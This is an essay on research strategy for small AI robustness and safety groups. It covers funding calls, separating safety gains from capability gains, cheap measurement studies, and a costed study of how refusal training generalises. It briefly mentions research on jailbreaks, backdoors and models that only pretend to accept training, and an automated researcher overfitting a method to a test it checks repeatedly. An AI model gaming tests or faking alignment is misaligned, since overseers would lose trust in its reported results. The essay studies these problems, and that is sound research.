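By 2025, Open Philanthropy's priorities were closer to attacks and wrongly learned goals than to shifts such as data from new hospitals or cameras. It planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical safety research (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The areas it marked as favourites include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), backdoors, and experiments on models that only pretend to accept their training. A grant could cover as little as API credits, which pay for queries to a company's model, according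 to a copy of the call for proposals that Narayanan (2025) sent to a university mailing list.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, listed as *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, is broader and invites research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Projects can last one to three years, with up to $1 million in the first tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the second. A first-tier grant would pay for many CLIP-scale runs, but few groups will win one.

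### Should researchers avoid what scale improves?

In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks said a researcher could easily train a model on ten times more data, see its safety test score rise, and publish the result as progress on safety. But the model has only become more capable in general, which would have happened anyway. He advises researchers to report measures of both safety and capability, and to show that a method improves safety more than the gain in capability would predict. Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness applies the same idea to distribution shift.

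This advice is especially good for small groups, because they can't compete with companies at raising accuracy. It can also help narrow down a vague goal such as truthfulness, which Hendrycks describes as a combination of accuracy, calibration and honesty, where honesty means that a model asserts what it believes. Every developer already works on accuracy, so a safety researcher can concentrate on honesty.

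The rule depends on a forecast, and in 2020 the forecast for effective robustness would have been wrong. Even so, the rule excludes a lot of weak work, such as reporting higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as a robustness result when accuracy on ImageNet rose just as much.

Others would work on such problems anyway, because scale may come too late or improve only the average case. A system that misreads one stop sign in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate, but a fleet that passes a million signs a day would make 100 mistakes. And while researchers wait for scale, patients at a hospital that already uses a tumour classifier remain exposed to its errors.

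This is a good argument for work that helps people while they wait, but most early robustness methods didn't help. Group DRO and WiSE-FT are exceptions that need little compute, and each addresses a specific failure that broad pretraining leaves in place. Someone who justifies a project by what people lose by waiting should therefore be able to show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training today.

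### Which cheap studies changed what developers did?

Measurement has the best record among research directions that need little compute. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 without a large training run, and OpenAI and Meta later tested their image models on it.

This is clear evidence of an effect on what developers measure, but there is much less evidence of one on how they train. Some of the researchers who traced CLIP's robustness to its data later helped build open datasets, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Google chose different data because of the study. It is also unclear whether any product uses WiSE-FT. OpenAI got CLIP's results without IRM, DANN or group DRO.

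Controlled studies can also correct a mistaken explanation. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that researchers at first credited CLIP's gains to its contrastive loss, until later experiments showed that its role had been overstated. They blame the delay in correcting this partly on the cost of pretraining, and think it led the field to settle on one approach too soon. Faster training on a few GPUs would help, but some of these questions will remain too expensive for most universities to study.

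Theory needs even less compute, though its record here is mixed. The theorem behind DANN led to a method that rarely helped, while Miller and colleagues used a Gaussian model to make a prediction about noise that held up in a simple experiment. A researcher without GPUs is probably better off working on a theory that someone can test this easily than on a bound nobody can measure.

Audits of open models are another option. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They expect academics to rely increasingly on such models, and want public compute to go to work that companies may neglect, including safety and interpretability. But companies then decide which models outsiders can study, and results may not carry over to newer models.

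Studies that use little compute can still attract citations. Among the language papers from 2020 to 2023 whose hardware Chen and colleagues could measure, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing capability each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. But citations don't show whether a paper led a developer to change anything, and many of the papers with less powerful hardware probably used models that someone else had trained.

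### Training people, and automating them

Robustness research may also be worth doing for the people it trains. *Pragmatic AI Safety* lists community building among the reasons to work on adversarial robustness, and suggests that research on backdoors could help safety researchers advance their careers. Many people who had worked on distribution shift went on to build, test or attack large models, but they might have done so after working on something else. Students also learn to run careful experiments even when the method they test fails, so this argument supports funding students more than it supports any particular topic.

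Automation may weaken the case for designing methods on a small scale. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were asked to fix, though it added a caveat about comparing them to 28 human researchers. If such systems become widely available, a student who tries one penalty term after another will be competing with software that can try far more.

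Even if research were automated, people would still have to decide which failures matter and whether a fix works outside the test used to develop it. IRM's success on Colored MNIST, for example, depended on tuning with test data. An automated researcher that can check its score thousands of times has even more opportunity to fit a method to one test. Tests it has never seen would become more valuable, and small groups can build those. Automation may also make measurement easier, so small groups might not keep this advantage.

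### One student's choice

A doctoral student with four A100s for a few weeks might be choosing between developing a new domain-generalisation algorithm and running a controlled study of how safety training generalises.

Of the two projects, the algorithm needs more compute. The first version of DomainBed trained 45,900 networks for nine methods, or 5,100 per method. At half an hour per network, testing one method this way would keep the four GPUs busy for about 27 days. Judging by earlier methods, the most likely result is another tie with ordinary training. If the algorithm does raise accuracy under shift, but only by raising ordinary accuracy, Miller and colleagues say it should compete with the best existing ways of raising ordinary accuracy, such as better architectures and training schedules. It would also have to help a model that has already had broad pretraining.

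For the other project, the student could use four language models from one open family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Versions without chat training are best, since earlier safety training would confuse the results. The student would train the models to refuse harmful requests, using two training sets. The first contains only single questions in English. The second has the same number of examples, but spreads them over several languages and longer conversations. With three random seeds, this makes $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ training runs. At five GPU-hours each, they would take 30 hours on the four GPUs.

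The test uses a situation missing from both training sets, such as harmful tasks that require the model to operate software. It also needs similarly worded harmless tasks, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look safe. The student should also ask each model directly whether a task is harmful, because a model that recognises the harm but carries out the task anyway has a different problem from one that doesn't understand the request.

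With $n$ test requests and a failure rate of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A failure rate of 20% measured on 1,000 requests has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points between two models is unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. It could still be due to the random seed, so researchers need to train each model with several seeds.

If failures fall steadily as the models grow, regardless of training set, the student has some evidence that scale will help. If failures stay level or rise, but the varied training set reduces them, developers have a change they can try. Finding no difference between the training sets would also be useful, because it would count against an easy and obvious remedy. Steinhardt explicitly values such null results in his call.

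The main risk is that results from small models won't hold for larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, saw emergent misalignment consistently only in very large models. The student should therefore ask a public programme for enough compute to repeat the main comparison on one much larger model. Without that test, the student shouldn't predict how frontier systems will behave.

The study is the better choice for most students in this position. The algorithm could be better for a student who works with several hospitals and has slides that no web crawl contains, especially if existing methods fail on them for a reason the student can identify. Even then, the student should first fine-tune a good pretrained model and average its weights with the original weights, since that might solve the problem.
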